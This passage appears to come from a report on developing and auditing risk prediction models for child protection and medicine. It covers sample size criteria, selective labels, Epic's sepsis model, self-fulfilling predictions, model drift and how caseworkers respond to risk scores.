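Developers traditionally wanted at least ten events (people with the outcome) for every predictor in the model. At a 2018 symposium, the biostatistician Richard Riley and his colleagues proposed a formula to replace this rule (abstracts in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*). They published their full criteria in 2019. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* lists the three criteria that the free software package pmsampsize applies to yes-or-no outcomes. A developer calculates a sample size for each criterion and uses the largest.

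1. The model should overfit only a little. A model fitted to few cases picks up chance patterns, and its high predictions then come out too high and its low ones too low. The shrinkage factor *S* is the number by which the developer would have to multiply the model's weights to correct this in new cases. The usual target is at least 0.9.
2. The share of variation that the model explains in its own training data should be only slightly higher than the share it will explain in new data.
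3. The sample should give a precise estimate of the overall risk.

The first criterion usually requires the most cases. If *p* is the number of predictors and *R*² is the share of variation that the developer expects the model to explain (in a version for yes-or-no outcomes named after Cox and Snell), the sample size is

*n* = *p* / [(*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)].

*Development and validation of a prognostic model*, a study of long COVID, required 1,006 patients, including about 222 with the outcome, based on 12 predictors, *S* = 0.932, *R*² = 0.15 and a base rate of 22 per cent. That is 18 events per predictor, well above the traditional minimum of ten.

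Rare outcomes increase the required *n* because this version of *R*² has a low maximum when the base rate is low. At a base rate of 1 per cent, even a perfect model can't exceed about 0.106. If a hotline model reaches 15 per cent of that maximum, *R*² is 0.016, and with *S* = 0.9 a model with 20 predictors needs about 11,200 cases and one with 100 predictors needs about 56,000. A common choice for the third criterion is to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points. That margin is too loose for a risk of 1 per cent, since 15 cases would satisfy it. Estimating the risk to within 0.2 percentage points, between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, takes about 9,500 cases.

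The required sample size depends heavily on the targets a developer chooses. In *A prediction model for the decline in renal function*, a study protocol for people with diabetes, it rises from 271 to 3,048 when *S* goes from 0.9 to 0.99. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) shows that the formula systematically underestimates the required sample when a model is very good at ranking people, and proposes a correction. The formula was made for regression models, and other methods may need more data. In a 2014 simulation, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg found that methods such as random forests and neural networks may need more than ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression to perform stably.

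Developers can also easily overestimate how adequate their sample is. The *p* in the formula covers every predictor the developer considered, including those left out of the final model. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a study of older patients with lung cancer, started with 23 candidate predictors and 136 events, or 5.9 events per predictor. The researchers used the data to cut the list to five, recalculated the figure as 27.2, and judged the sample adequate. The higher figure is misleading because they had already used the same 136 events to choose the five predictors.

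Many developers do not calculate the sample size they need. Only 11 of the 53 suicide studies explained how they arrived at their sample size. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites an earlier review by Wynants and colleagues, in which 67 per cent of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

A county that buys a finished model still needs enough cases to test it. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) sets out Riley's formulas for calculating the number needed. One formula is based on the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes, which should be 1 if the model gets the overall risk right. With *N* test cases and a base rate *φ*, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √((1 − *φ*)/(*Nφ*)). For 10,000 calls and a base rate of 1 per cent,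 this is about 0.1. Even if the model predicted exactly the number of harmed children observed, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from 0.82 to 1.22.

### Why small groups run out of data first

Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 children belong to a small ethnic minority, and that 8 of these come to harm. If the tool flags 6 of the 8, its sensitivity for the group is 75 per cent, with an interval from 41 to 93 per cent. If its sensitivity for everyone else is 70 per cent, an auditor cannot tell whether the tool detects harm better or much worse in the minority. The auditor can estimate the group's false positive rate more precisely because it is based on 792 unharmed children. If that rate is 10 per cent, the margin of error is about 2 points. Audits can therefore detect unequal false alarms with far fewer records than they need to detect unequal missed harm, and an agency that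 reports no significant difference in missed harm may have had too few harmed children to detect one.

Predictions are also less certain for small groups. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose a way to express this uncertainty that doctors can understand. They calculate how many patients exactly like the one being assessed would give an average outcome as uncertain as that patient's prediction. For a predicted risk *r* with standard error *s*, this number is *r*(1 − *r*)/*s*². A prediction of 6 per cent with a standard error of 2 points corresponds to about 140 such patients. If the standard error is 4 points, as it might be for a patient from a group with few records, the number falls to about 35. The calculation assumes that the model is correct, so 35 is, if anything, too high.

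Riley and colleagues have since extended their criteria in this direction. *A Decomposition of Fisher's Information*, a three-part series whose first part appeared in 2025, covers the sample size needed for "fair and precise" models. Before collecting data, a developer can use this approach to check how wide the uncertainty around individual risks will be, including within subgroups. A sample large enough for the whole population may well be too small to give precise estimates for its smaller groups.

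### The Fragile Families Challenge

More records would help with all this, but only up to a point. The best evidence comes from a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 US families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received about 13,000 variables on each family up to the child's ninth year, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. These outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction, and a parent losing a job. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back.

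A total of 160 teams sent in valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent for each of the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a regression with four predictors that an expert had chosen.

The contest could not show whether the teams had too few families or whether the outcomes were unpredictable from such data. In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues addressed this question by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. Learning error is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for all families with the same recorded features, and it shrinks as the number of families grows. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among families with the same recorded features. Adding more families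 does not reduce it, although better features might.

Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. They learned of events that happened after the last survey used for prediction, and of circumstances that no survey had asked about. The grandmother's move last week in the hotline example is one such event. Forty interviews can't measure how much of the failure is irreducible, but they make it plausible that much of it would remain with a far bigger sample.

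Newer models have had more data. Savcisens and colleagues trained life2vec, which uses the kind of neural network that underlies language models, on the registered life events of millions of Danes. It predicted early death clearly better than earlier models did. But death is a different kind of outcome from school grades or eviction, and few agencies have records like Denmark's. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' model of German jobseekers had far more cases than the contest, yet it explained no more of the variation than the contest's better results.

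### When equally accurate models disagree

When chance strongly affects the data, many different models usually fit them about equally well. Two of these models may have the same AUC and still give the same person very different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In the table of 10,000 cases, two tools could each catch 70 harmed children and each raise 990 false alarms, yet flag largely different families. A family might then get a visit because of which model the county installed, and the county would find it hard to explain why.

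A developer can measure how stable a model's scores are by refitting the model many times on different samples. For heart disease, *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* drew 1,000 random samples of each size from a large database, fitted a model to each sample, and compared each patient's 1,000 scores. A small agency can't draw fresh samples, but it can resample its own records with replacement, refit the model each time, and see how much each person's score changes.

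In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a professional sees one of these scores, using a selective US university's 2022 admissions. They built two models of the same type to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one using the previous year's applications and the other using the previous two years'. The models' AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 on held-out applications from the previous year, and 0.81 and 0.82 on early applications from the new admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw one model's score, as a decile from 1 to 10, next to each of 19,545 applications, and a random draw decided which model it came from.

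The two models put 73 per cent of applicants in different deciles. For about four in ten the gap was at least two deciles, and disagreement was most common in the middle of the range. Yet showing officers one score rather than the other made little difference. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with no effect. The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement.

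This result is encouraging for human review, but the evidence is limited. The interval around the estimate extends to about 1 percentage point, and only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so the data do not rule out a favourable score raising an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers gave the score some weight but discounted small differences, or hardly looked at it. If they hardly looked at it, the experiment would show that a score people ignore does no harm, which is a weak reason to buy one. The experiment also does not show that the decisions were good, since there is no agreed right answer in admissions.

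The setting also put little pressure on officers to follow the score. The university presented it as a rough signal for directing attention and never used it as a cut-off. The officers were experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to read. A hotline screener who has only a few minutes and must explain every departure from the score to a supervisor may behave quite differently.

### Remedies for scarce data

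The simplest remedy is to use fewer predictors. In Riley's formula, halving the number of predictors, *p*, halves the number of cases needed for the same *R*², and the loss of accuracy is often small. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* reported an AUC of 0.864 for logistic regression and 0.867 for XGBoost, a much more flexible method. In the study of young people with depression, deep learning and random forests lost their accuracy on patients from outside the original sample, while simpler models kept it. The drawback is that a short list leaves out rare but very informative facts, such as an earlier attempt to strangle a partner. People who know the field should choose the list before anyone looks at the outcomes, for the reason the lung cancer study illustrates.

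Regularisation keeps the long list of predictors but limits their weights. The developer fits the model by minimising its error plus a penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared weights, so that a predictor gets a large weight only if the data support it strongly. This reduces overfitting, but the developer has to choose *λ*, usually by trying different values on the same few cases. In 2021 Riley and colleagues found that with small samples the choice of penalty is so uncertain that the resulting models can be unreliable. Regularisation also shrinks the weights of rare but important predictors, because few cases support them.

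Developers can also add knowledge from outside the data. Suppose a county has records of only 10 families of a certain kind, and children came to harm in 3 of them. A rate of 30 per cent based on 10 families is unreliable. If experienced caseworkers believe the rate for such families is about 10 per cent, the developer can treat this belief (the prior) as 20 additional families with 2 cases of harm. The combined estimate is 5 in 30, or 17 per cent. The prior affects the estimate less as real cases accumulate, but this happens slowly when outcomes are rare, so any prejudice in the caseworkers' belief, for example about poor families, stays in the score for years. The number 20 is also a judgement, and the developer should publish it and show how the scores change with other values.

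Pooling works in much the same way, but the additional families come from other places. The developers of Colorado's hotline model, for instance, trained it on statewide data. A county with few cases then relies mostly on the pooled estimate, and a large one mostly on its own. Pooling gives poor estimates when places differ in ways the model doesn't account for, such as when one county counts an empty fridge as neglect and its neighbour does not. It can also reduce trust in the tool. Researchers had validated Structured Decision Making in California only for the state as a whole. Nash thought this had strengthened Los Angeles caseworkers' doubts about it, and he recommended a local test.

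A more recent option is TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It was trained on millions of artificial datasets to make predictions from small tables. It takes seconds to make predictions for a new table of up to about 10,000 rows, and on standard benchmarks it beat carefully tuned conventional methods on average. For an agency with 2,000 records, it is well worth comparing with a simple regression. But its assumptions about data come from the artificial datasets, it is harder to explain to a parent or a judge than a points-based score, and good average performance on benchmarks doesn't guarantee much for an outcome with 14 positive cases. The county also has only those 14 positive cases for testing, whichever method it uses.

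### Language models and rare diseases

A hospital may have seen only a handful of patients with a given rare disease. General language models partly get around this because they have learned from textbooks and journals instead of the hospital's records. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven of these models the admission records of 158 patients, covering nine rare blood diseases, with the diagnoses removed. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right disease among its ten suggestions for 70 per cent of patients.

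All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases. These four had fewer publications than all but one of the diseases on which the models did well, and their patients' records contained fewer informative keywords, so scarcity remains a problem even for models trained on the literature. ChatGPT-4o's answers were also unstable when the researchers gave it the same record five times. The overlap between its lists was only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

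Yu and colleagues had 28 doctors diagnose five cases each, first alone and then with the output of a language model. The less experienced doctors improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model had missed the right diagnosis, the doctors often failed to improve and sometimes did worse.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found larger gains with newer models. Three of the four models they tested each gave the right diagnosis first in 36 of 40 written cases, or 90 per cent (confidence interval 77 to 96). After seeing one model's suggestions, senior orthopaedic doctors improved from 59 to 83 per cent and mid-career doctors from 42 to 69 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from having more time to think, because the doctors went through the same 40 cases twice on the same day and no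 comparison group had a second try without the model.

Every patient in both studies had a rare disease, so neither study measured how often a language model suggests one for a patient with a common condition. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients at a clinic has a rare disease, and that the model names it 90 per cent of the time but also names a rare disease first for 5 per cent of the other patients. Fewer than 2 per cent of its rare diagnoses would be correct. A doctor might still be right to follow up each of these diagnoses with a cheap blood test, but probably not with a biopsy.

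## Working with records shaped by earlier decisions

An agency's past decisions determine which outcomes it can record. This problem is harder to notice than a shortage of records, and a database with millions of rows can have it as badly as a small one.

### Selective labels

Suppose a county receives 100 reports about families with no history in its databases. Ten of the callers describe something alarming, so the screener sends an investigator, who finds harm in five of those cases. The screener closes the other 90. Two children in those families also come to harm, but the county never finds out.

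| | Reports | Children harmed | Does the county know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Closed | 90 | 2 | No |
| Total | 100 | 7 | |

The true rate of harm is 7 per cent. But the investigated cases include ten families with no history, five of them with harm, so a model fitted to those cases gives every such family a risk of 50 per cent. The usual test won't reveal the error, because the test cases also come from investigations. Half of the families with no history in those cases show harm too, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

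*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the error in symbols. Let *X* be the recorded features, *Y* the outcome and *D* = 1 a decision to investigate. The developer wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), but the records give P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1). The two are equal if, among families with the same records, the screener's choice was unrelated to the danger. If she had drawn her ten families at random, she would have found harm in about 7 per cent of them on average. But she chose them because of what the caller said, which the model doesn't have.

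More records of the same kind don't help. With 10,000 reports, the county investigates 1,000 and finds harm in 500, again 50 per cent, with a confidence interval of 47 to 53. A more capable model doesn't help either, since 50 per cent is the best possible prediction for the cases the developer fits it to. Recording what callers say would solve part of the problem, because the model could then predict 50 per cent for the alarming calls only, but it would still have no outcomes for the quiet ones.

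If the county's threshold for a visit is 10 per cent, a score of 50 would send investigators to all 100 families, although the risk in the 90 quiet cases is about 2 per cent. In bail decisions, the error probably runs the other way. Judges release the defendants they think are safe, so a model fitted to released defendants will underestimate the risk of those they jailed. Money also affects which outcomes the court can record. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes, a defendant may not pay the bail a judge sets, and the court learns how he behaves on release only if he gets out.

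Checks for fairness can fail in the same way. Coston and colleagues cite a study of consumer lending in which disparities were notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. In another study, of police stops in New York, error rates were equal across groups among the people police had stopped, but differed significantly among all residents.

### Remedies and what each one assumes

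In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem with bail records. Their way around it uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100. The court knows what all 90 of the lenient judge's defendants did. An analyst has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and pretends that the judge had jailed them too. That leaves 80 defendants with known outcomes, whom the analyst can compare with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, the algorithm chose the extra ten better than the strict judge did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues used this method, called contraction, to show that algorithms can outperform some judges. (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later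 studied bail judges who override an algorithm.)

The comparison works only if courts assign cases more or less at random, so that both judges see similar defendants. The judge must also influence the outcome only by releasing or jailing people. This condition fails if the lenient judge also orders more drug treatment. The comparison also provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

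When each screener at a hotline takes the next call in the queue, calls are assigned to screeners almost at random. Suppose one screener investigates 10 of 100 families with no history and finds 5 cases of harm, while another investigates 30 of 100 and finds 6. The second screener found one more case in 20 extra investigations, so the rate among these borderline calls is about 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent among the calls the first screener investigated. This assumes that the second screener would also have investigated the calls that the first one did. A real county would need thousands of calls for a reliable estimate.

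A developer can also treat the missing outcomes as unknown and calculate the range of possible harm rates. In the example, between 0 and 90 of the closed cases involved harm, so the overall rate is between 5 and 95 per cent. If the closed calls were no more dangerous on average than the investigated ones, the upper limit falls to 50 per cent. If the county can defend the claim that they were at most a fifth as dangerous, it falls to 14 per cent. That last range still includes the 10 per cent threshold, so knowing that a family has no history isn't enough to decide whether to visit.

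*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds when the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm does, and only for certain ways of counting errors. Its single estimates require two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, those with missing outcomes must be no different from the rest, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being investigated. The first assumption fails in the example whenever the screener bases her decision on something the caller says that isn't in the recorded features.

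Some researchers fill the gaps with the professionals' judgment. If experienced screeners nearly always close a certain kind of call, the developer records "no harm" for those calls and relies on observed outcomes for the rest. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations where, as at a real hotline, outcomes are known only for cases that a person has screened in. Combining the two kinds of label gave the best performance in every scenario except the method's known failure mode. The method depends on the experts being right when they agree. If they share a prejudice, the developer records it as fact, and observed outcomes can't correct it because there are none for those calls.

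Data from another source need a weaker assumption. Hospitals record children's injuries whether or not the county investigated their families, so the county can compare injury rates in closed and investigated cases. This comparison assumes that doctors notice injuries equally well in both groups. But a doctor who knows about an investigation may look harder for signs of abuse, and a family that fears one may stay away from the hospital. Hospital records also miss most neglect.

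Finally, the county can collect some of the missing outcomes by reviewing a random sample of the calls it closes. Suppose it closes 9,000 calls from families with no history and visits 900 of them at random. It would find harm in about 20, a rate of 2.2 per cent with an interval from 1.4 to 3.4. Combined with the results of the 1,000 ordinary investigations, this gives an overall rate between 6.3 and 8.1 per cent. Random review is probably the best remedy for a county that wants trustworthy scores for calls like these, because the county can guarantee the randomness rather than assume it.

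But about 880 families would get a visit from an investigator without any specific reason, and the county may have no legal power to send one. A less intrusive option is for a second screener to reread a random sample of closed files or phone the teacher again, which would find less but wouldn't frighten families. The county could also randomise only the calls on which two experienced screeners disagree, though it would then learn nothing about the calls that clearly raise little concern. Closing alarming calls at random would be indefensible. In medicine, the review may be only an extra blood test, so a hospital has less excuse for not knowing what happens to the patients it doesn't treat.

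### The Epic sepsis model

Earlier decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2018, used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor's order could therefore raise a patient's score and trigger an alert for sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. When it raised an alert, the patient had a 12 per cent chance of having sepsis later in the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh,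 one of the researchers, traced the gap to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. In effect, he said, "they developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". He added that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis wasn't wrong.

A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital measured how much the timing mattered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for scores from the whole stay, 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Some drop is expected because patients are harder to tell apart before they become very ill. But the model was hardly better than chance before the doctor suspected anything, which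 is when a warning is most useful.

Other hospitals had similar results. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between sites.

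In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. When they used the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the reference time, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version depends far less on the doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

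It still raises many false alarms, with a precision of 13 to 26 per cent at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so hospitals can't safely copy each other's settings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports that the second version has an AUC of 0.86 when each patient is counted once and 0.62 when each prediction is counted. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse, who has to act on one prediction when an alert appears.

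Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, ran the second version silently, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report an AUC of 0.89 for the definition of sepsis on which the group had trained the model. The AUC didn't fall when they used only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, which seems too generous given the lactate result. However, average precision rose in the same analysis, so a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall in AUC.

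Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Tools that shape their own training data

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the four-site test, which is that doctors could see the alerts. The definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ failure, so an alert that leads a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics can help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived, but this is only mildly reassuring because the old version had also been producing alerts, and the earlier rates may include the same effect.

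At a hotline, this effect can grow from year to year. Suppose a county has two neighbourhoods with 2,000 reported families each, and children come to harm in 7 per cent of the families in both. In the first year, the county investigates 600 randomly chosen families in the north and 200 in the south. It finds 42 cases of harm in the north and 14 in the south. If the developer counts every closed report as "no harm", the model rates northern families as three times as risky. The county then moves 100 visits from the south to the north. It now finds 49 cases in the north and 7 in the south, and the next model rates northern families as seven times as risky, although the rate of harm is still 7 per cent in both neighbourhoods.

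Leaving out the closed reports would fix the problem in this example, because the rate among investigated families is 7 per cent in both places. This works only because the county chose families at random within each neighbourhood. If screeners choose families based on what callers say, leaving out the closed reports brings back the error of 50 per cent.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A tool can also change the outcome itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,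 so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that the hospital used to treat everybody.

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: hospital treats everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: hospital treats slow-growing tumours only | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

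The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse, and the hospital's decisions make that prediction come true. As a result, twenty more patients die and the AUC goes up.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it, and harmful if some group then has worse outcomes than before. They prove that a model can be both. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC even without extreme treatment effects. The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the patients at highest risk, a treatment that works will lower the AUC, and a hospital that judges the model by its AUC might stop using it even though it saves lives.

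Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 50 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30 per cent survived. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it was useless for their decisions. Either treatment didn't change, or it changed only for patients for whom the change made no difference.

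The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals or hotlines are like that, so an agency can't tell from a change in AUC whether its own tool does harm. But the warning against relying on accuracy doesn't depend on these details. In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the monitoring plans of the US and European medicines regulators focus mostly on predictive performance. The researchers want hospitals to track treatments and patient outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial.

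Sometimes nobody can tell that a prediction fulfilled itself. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies patients ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, if a model puts their chance of survival below 10 per cent. Stem-cell transplant patients fall below this threshold, go without ECMO and die more often. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital won't notice, because it no longer uses it on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds the case in which the patient would have died anyway. The prediction then changes only how the patient dies, but the doctors still can't learn whether it was right.

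### Drift and when to retrain

Feedback is one cause of drift, the loss of fit between a model and the cases it scores. Drift also has more ordinary causes, such as a clinic that stops sending its records or a new law that makes courts slower to remove children.

Changes in the inputs show up much sooner than changes in outcomes. Suppose a county gets 250 calls a week and normally flags 13 per cent of them. With only chance variation, the number of flags will fall between about 22 and 43 in most weeks, so a week with 55 means that the calls or the data have changed. But if the target is placement within two years, a full check of calibration in October 2026 can only use calls from before October 2024. The county also needs a faster measure, perhaps placement within three months, and should ask screeners what looks odd.

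Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their test, which lasted more than five months, and found no drift. Since no clinician saw the scores, the test could not show whether people's reactions to them would cause drift. Wong and colleagues write that there is "no standard solution" for that kind of drift.

What to do depends on the cause. If a data feed has broken, the county should repair it and leave the model alone. If the model still ranks families well but its predictions are too low overall, recalibration may be enough. For example, if the model predicts placement for 5 per cent of children and 8 per cent go into care, the developer can multiply everyone's odds by about 1.65, which raises a prediction of 27 per cent to 38 per cent. Recalibration takes far fewer cases than building a new model. Retraining makes sense when the ranking has got worse, the cause is a lasting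 change in the families or in policy, and the county has enough new cases with known outcomes.

Retraining a model is dangerous when outcomes have improved because the tool works. Families whom the visits protected now look safe in the records, so a refitted model gives them low scores and the visits stop. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2021) describes this problem. To avoid it, the developer has to predict what would happen without a visit, which Coston and colleagues say is possible if the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. At a minimum, the county has to store the score the screener saw, the model version, the decision and any help the family received. Without these records, nobody can later distinguish a family that was never in danger from one that the county helped.

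Before a new version goes live, the agency can run it silently alongside the old one. This is worth doing, but the old tool still affects the records. All four health systems in the test of Epic's second version had used alerts from the first, so those alerts probably influenced the local records used for tuning. A hospital that has had alerts since 2018 may have no recent records of patients whose doctors worked without them.

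## Studying the setting in which the tool will be used

A model can do well on stored records and in a silent run but still fail once staff have to work with it. In 2018 nurses in Thai clinics started using a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Patients had waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, and the system was meant to give the nurse a result within minutes. On stored images, its sensitivity and specificity had both exceeded 90 per cent.

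For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 of these clinics. Only two had a screening room that staff could darken enough for a good photograph. The developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs, and in the first six months it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images. Under the study's rules, the nurse then had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if she saw no sign of disease. Some nurses advised patients not to take part, to spare them the trip. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

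The model itself was probably not the weak point. A later trial at nine Thai sites (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) found a sensitivity of 91 per cent for sight-threatening disease. But a morning in one of the clinics might have revealed the lighting problem before anyone wrote the referral rule. Professionals also often don't use decision support. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) cites a review in which clinicians used it on only 34.2 per cent of the occasions when they could have.

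### Two child protection offices

Before building a tool, a developer should find out who holds which information, how much time there is for each decision, who is to blame for each kind of error, what the agency can do after the tool flags a case, and how the people affected by the agency's decisions regard it. Two studies of child protection offices show how these facts affect how staff use a tool's score.

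For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's hotline, which had used its score for about five years. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the score, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Screeners only make recommendations. A supervisor decides, and must go through an override process to close a report with a score of 18 or more.

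*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams discussed 207 reports and decided together which to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score with the same scale and target as Allegheny's and told them to look at it only after a first discussion.

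Staff in both offices had information that the model lacked. In one Allegheny case, the father's record seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller had raised concerns about a visiting relative. Screeners also considered why someone had called. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score.

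The staff knew much less about the model. Allegheny deliberately told them little about the model's variables and weights, so that they couldn't manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They guessed, and sometimes ran the score with and without a family member to see how it changed. Many believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise it, but additional children lower it. In Douglas County, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model didn't use them. A team that believes this may wrongly attribute a high score to a father's old conviction and dismiss it.

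The Douglas County teams had little time. They spent about 12 minutes on an average report, including just under three on the first discussion. If a developer adds an explanation that takes two minutes to read, the team has to cut something else or get through fewer reports. Scores also have to arrive on time. Douglas County's model ran once a day, at the close of business, so reports that came in after 5 pm had no score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) report that in another large US county, the case-management software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones.

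In both offices, staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One Douglas County caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the placement rate for every score, which the teams could have used to agree on a threshold, but they discussed only the score. Allegheny's staff had the same trouble with scores between about 10 and 14. Yet all four supervisors and some of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure about a case. If such cases also tend to get middling scores, the tool gives staff the least help with them.

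The Douglas County teams took a score that agreed with their decision as confirmation and found reasons to discount one that didn't. They said the model lacked context, or gave too much weight to old history or to single factors such as alcohol. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. These reasons may often have been valid, since the model had no information about the current report. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision, although those scores lacked the same information.

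They found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, with scores of 16 and 20, both towards more scrutiny of the family. They also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Given the confidence interval, a score ten points higher could go with anything from 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The tool was also new, and the teams knew they were on camera.

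### Blame and capacity

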